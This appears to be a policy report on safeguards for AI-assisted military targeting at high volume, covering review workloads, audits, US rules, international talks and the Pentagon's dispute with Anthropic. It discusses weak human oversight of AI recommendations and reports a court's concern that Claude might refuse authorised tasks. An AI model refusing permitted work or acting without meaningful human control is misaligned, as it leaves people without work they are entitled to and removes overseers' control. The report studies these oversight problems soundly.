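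Better information can also calm a crisis. If 30 launchers leave their base, a government with poor intelligence may assume that an attack is coming. With good intelligence, it might see that the launchers carry no missiles and that no other units are moving, and conclude that this is an exercise. In the calculation, that would lower the estimated chance of attack from 60 per cent back to 30, below either threshold.

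The same information reassures one side and threatens the other. A government that can see all of its rival's launchers knows that none is about to fire, but the rival knows that all of them are exposed. Information therefore calms a crisis most reliably when the side that has it can't use it to destroy the other's forces. Bunkers, dispersal and spare command posts help by making that harder. If they reduced the harm from being hit first from 90 units back to 60, the threshold would return to 75 per cent without anyone giving up their software.

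Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation in Chinese military journals from 2024 and 2025, although Bresnick had found that experts worried about it a few years earlier. The two studies used different sets of articles, so experts may not have changed their minds. One article that Wang and colleagues cite does warn that AI weapons could make military intervention easier to start, but the warning is about intervention by a "hegemonic country", not by China.

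## Which safeguards and rules still work at high volume?

Before the Minab strike, senior officials reportedly ignored software warnings about old intelligence to save time. Officials are most likely to ignore a safeguard when the work it requires grows with the target list.

The table roughly estimates what the safeguards would require of a headquarters that strikes 342 targets a day, the average in Iran. It assumes that reviewers reject half of all nominations, so they see 684 a day, of which 210 are urgent. The other inputs are invented.

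| Safeguard | Daily cost | What makes the cost grow |
|---|---|---|
| Review scaled to risk | 188 person-hours, against 342 if every nomination gets half an hour | Nominations, especially difficult ones |
| Second source for every urgent target | 105 hours of drone flying, at half an hour each | Urgent nominations |
| Expiry dates on target data | 28 person-hours to recheck 10,000 stored sites every 90 days, at 15 minutes each | Size of the database |
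| Random audits | 40 person-hours for ten approved and ten rejected nominations, at two hours each | Precision wanted |
| Cap of 20 nominations per reviewer | 35 reviewers | Nominations |
| Planted errors, one for every 50 nominations | 7 person-hours | Nominations, slowly |
| Power to slow down | 17 postponed strikes, if staff hold one approved target in 20 | Doubtful targets |

### Checks on each target

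The best evidence for matching the amount of review to the risk comes from medicine. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with about 80,000 women, two radiologists read the X-rays of half the women, as is normal in Sweden. For the other half, software scored the X-rays for risk. One radiologist read them all, and a second read only those with the highest scores. According to the first results, from 2023, this cut the reading work by 44 per cent, and the radiologists found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the other group. The software also marked suspicious spots, which may explain some of the additional cancers found.

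At least one radiologist looked at every image in the trial, but the controller proposed at the US Army War College would let software handle every step before the last for some targets. Tumours also don't adapt, whereas an enemy who learns that isolated vehicles get the shortest check can put decoys in isolated spots. A staff could make this harder by sorting targets on facts that the detector doesn't supply, such as the distance to the nearest home and the age of the intelligence. It could also give the full half-hour check to a random 5 per cent of the targets it sorted as simple. With 900 simple targets at five minutes each, this would add about 19 person-hours and let the staff estimate how often the sorting was wrong.

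Checking a second source has worked under extreme time pressure. US missile-warning crews look for confirmation from both satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, and radars, which detect the missile. In November 1979, training data got into the live warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles, and recognised the error within minutes.

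A second source is easier to get when sensors are already watching the target. A staff hunting mobile launchers often has to send a drone, which Russia or China might shoot down. Requiring a second source also lets some real targets escape, like the silent launchers in the earlier sensor fusion example. The requirement is much easier to meet for buildings, because a recent satellite image may be enough, but the second source must be independent of the original record. Staff reviewed the Minab school several times and still left the false entry in place.

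Expiry dates deal with that problem more directly. Aviation authorities update charts and navigation databases on a fixed 28-day cycle, so pilots can tell at once whether theirs are current. A target database could also give each record an expiry date, with longer periods for a runway than for a shed. Even with a two-year limit, the Minab record would have expired long before the war.

An expired record should block a strike until someone rechecks it or an officer signs an override, because staff can ignore a warning. But if 3,000 records expired just before a war, rechecking them would take 750 person-hours, and hurried staff might instead renew them all with one click.

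### Limits on what one reviewer approves

US law already caps a similar kind of work. A laboratory worker who examines cervical smears for cancer may read at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must spend at least eight hours on them, which allows just under five minutes per slide. Congress acted in 1988, after press reports that overworked technicians were missing cancers. One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target. At that pace, a reviewer would finish 100 in 33 minutes.

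The smear rule shows that a government can enforce a cap on tiring visual work, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the cap prevents. A cap on targets per reviewer would force a commander to find more reviewers or strike less. It would also need a minimum time per nomination, because a reviewer could otherwise rush through 20 nominations in ten minutes and then stop.

Letting reviewers postpone strikes requires almost no extra staff, but pressure from above can easily make that power worthless. A reviewer who postpones 17 strikes a day will have to explain the delays to superiors who may be counting targets. Recording who postponed each strike and who overruled them would at least identify the commander who made the decision.

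Some evidence from Afghanistan suggests that restraint can save lives. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces there, ordered strict limits on air strikes against houses. The United Nations attributed 596 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces that year, 28 per cent fewer than in 2008. The order covered only half the year, and earlier orders had also called for restraint, so its own effect is uncertain.

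### Finding out whether reviewers catch mistakes

Random audits suit high volume best, because auditors need to check about the same number of cases for a list of 100,000 targets as for a list of 1,000. Suppose 5 per cent of approved targets are mistakes and the auditors recognise every mistake they examine. If they check ten approved targets a day, they have a 40 per cent chance of finding a mistake on the first day and a 97 per cent chance within a week. By then, though, the headquarters will have struck about 120 wrong targets, so an audit can reveal that mistakes are being made but protects few of the people on the current list.

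Auditors should also check a sample of rejected nominations, because a staff that dismisses real launchers will otherwise never find out. Someone other than the commander should choose the sample. US rules similarly require laboratories to recheck at least 10 per cent of the cervical smear cases that a technician has judged normal.

Planted errors address a different weakness, people's tendency to overlook rare things. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search pictures resembling X-rays of baggage. They missed 7 per cent of the target objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. People who review an accurate detector's labels face the same problem, because few of the labels are wrong. Airports counter this by inserting images of weapons into real baggage scans and afterwards telling the screener that the images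 were planted.

A headquarters could add known tankers, schools and decoys to its reviewers' queues in the same way. It would be safer to begin with exercises, because during a war the software would have to remove every planted item before it reached the officer who approves strikes. Nobody appears to have published a version of the West Point experiment with a working targeting staff.

### What US rules require now

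No public US rule appears to set a minimum checking time or a cap on nominations. The Pentagon's best-known rule on the subject is Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be designed to allow people "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably doesn't cover the Maven Smart System when that system recommends a target to a person. People also disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions for that reason.

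On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated directive. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story, reports that he gave the Pentagon 90 days to produce it. That deadline passed on 3 September, and no new text appears to be public.

The Pentagon has also revised its joint targeting manual, but the latest edition available to the public is from 2018. The new edition, approved in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. That would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The manual also has new material on reducing civilian harm, and it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop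 for critical operational decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't contradict the manual, because the Pentagon was describing current practice rather than possible future systems.

Congress may add firmer rules. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation bill for 2027, which contains a section on autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to do the following:

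- let human operators supervise them, intervene and shut them down
- give those operators adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- pass tests in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt

The draft would also require the Pentagon to log failures and near misses, and would bar it from letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The logging requirement is the most useful part of the draft for high-volume targeting because it would give auditors records to examine. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and how much it would restrict MSS depends on which systems the final text covers.

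The committee took most of this language from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and also used parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly wanted to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's proposed AI Guardrails Act would bar the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons unless a person authorises it, and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons. An officer who clicked "accept" without looking would probably still count as having authorised a strike, so the act would do little about hurried approvals.

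None of this was law in early December. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee. On 4 December, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported that congressional leaders might release the combined text within days. The leaders could still have dropped or weakened the AI provisions.

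### Who would enforce the rules?

The Senate draft would add the testing to the duties of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut by about half in 2025, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funds by two-thirds.

The civilian-protection staff has shrunk even more. At 342 targets a day, the one specialist left at the US command that ran the Iran campaign would have had less than two minutes per target in a ten-hour shift.

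The Pentagon could also write safeguards into its contracts, but its guidance doesn't make this easy. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an invented AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main process for buying software. The core guidance dealt well with step-by-step development and general cybersecurity, but gave little or no direction on managing training data, deciding when to retrain a model, or responding when its accuracy falls. The controls for human oversight were in supplementary documents, and Lugo and Davis conclude that each office is left to interpret them for itself. They tested written policy rather than real contracts, and programme managers may well ask for more than the guidance requires.

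Witnesses at the congressional hearing of 16 September 2026 doubted that pressing an approval button amounts to control. Critics at the hearing also warned that AI targeting could move faster than people can authenticate it, Oliverio reported. Their warning wasn't based on measurements, but it fits what the Israeli officers said about Lavender. The Senate draft would partly address the complaint by requiring better information for operators and a way to intervene. It wouldn't give them more time, which would require more reviewers or fewer targets.

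### The gap in international rules

States have debated autonomous weapons in Geneva for years under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS) have no equivalent forum, although governments sometimes discuss them in wider talks on military AI. The law of war covers any strike that an AI-DSS helps to plan, but it has no rules specific to such software.

Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, say states could add AI-DSS to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. They think the evidence could justify any of these and that the choice will depend on political will. They recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed, apply lessons about human oversight from the weapons talks, and fund research on problems specific to AI-DSS.

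Adding AI decision support systems (AI-DSS) to the Geneva talks would bring in diplomats who already know the subject. But those talks work by consensus, and some states might use the wider agenda to delay an agreement on weapons. A separate process could focus on the problem of people relying too much on software, though it might take years to produce a text. Taking no specific approach requires no effort now, but systems that militaries already use for thousands of targets would get less scrutiny than weapons that are still fairly rare.

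In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed a non-binding declaration of principles. The United States and China did not sign. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen later that year that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Neither government has explained what a person must do to count as involved, so an officer who approves 400 targets a day could count as involved in every one of those decisions. They also haven't explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

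### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also try to set limits through its contract. Anthropic, whose Claude model was then part of MSS, wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Neither restriction would have limited how many targets officers could approve with Claude's help. Anthropic says it had agreed to drop all its other restrictions (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be allowed to use Claude for anything it considered lawful. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. In August a California judge struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk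 designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised tasks (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). The dissenting judge wrote that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law meant (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s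 Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

### Binding limits or existing law?

Supporters of binding limits want Congress to set them in law instead of leaving them to contracts. The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, calls for robust guardrails in the 2027 defence bill. Supporters have a good argument, because the law of war requires only feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on the pace the commander has chosen. A commander who orders 1,000 strikes in a day can claim that there was no time for longer checks.

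Opponents reply that the law already forbids careless attacks and that extra rules would slow only the side that obeys them. When Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, he said the "pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The new targeting manual includes a similar argument, that faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. Rivals would also find it hard to agree on a limit on pace, because neither side could see how long the other's officers spent on each target.

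Speed is a strong argument against a compulsory half-hour check when a launcher is about to fire, because the check would often give it time to fire and leave. The argument is much weaker for a building on a list drawn up before the war, especially when the attacker chooses the day. At the average pace of strikes in Iran, giving each struck target half an hour of review would take 18 reviewers, which is a small staff for a campaign that fired hundreds of cruise missiles. An enemy who knew about the rule would also gain little, since a building can't be moved in half an hour.

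A binding rule could apply to planned targets and exempt urgent ones. Commanders might respond by calling more targets urgent, so the rule would need to require a record of who labeled each target urgent and why. The headquarters should keep its criteria for sorting targets secret, because an enemy could use them to place decoys where checks are lightest.

Minab can be cited in support of both enforcing existing law and adding new rules. The UN mission found a breach of an existing duty, which suggests that the law was adequate and the problem was that it wasn't followed. But vetting by the intelligence agencies and review by a civilian-harm specialist were both optional. Congress could require both checks for planned targets without first defining autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon would have to rehire some of the specialists it has cut.
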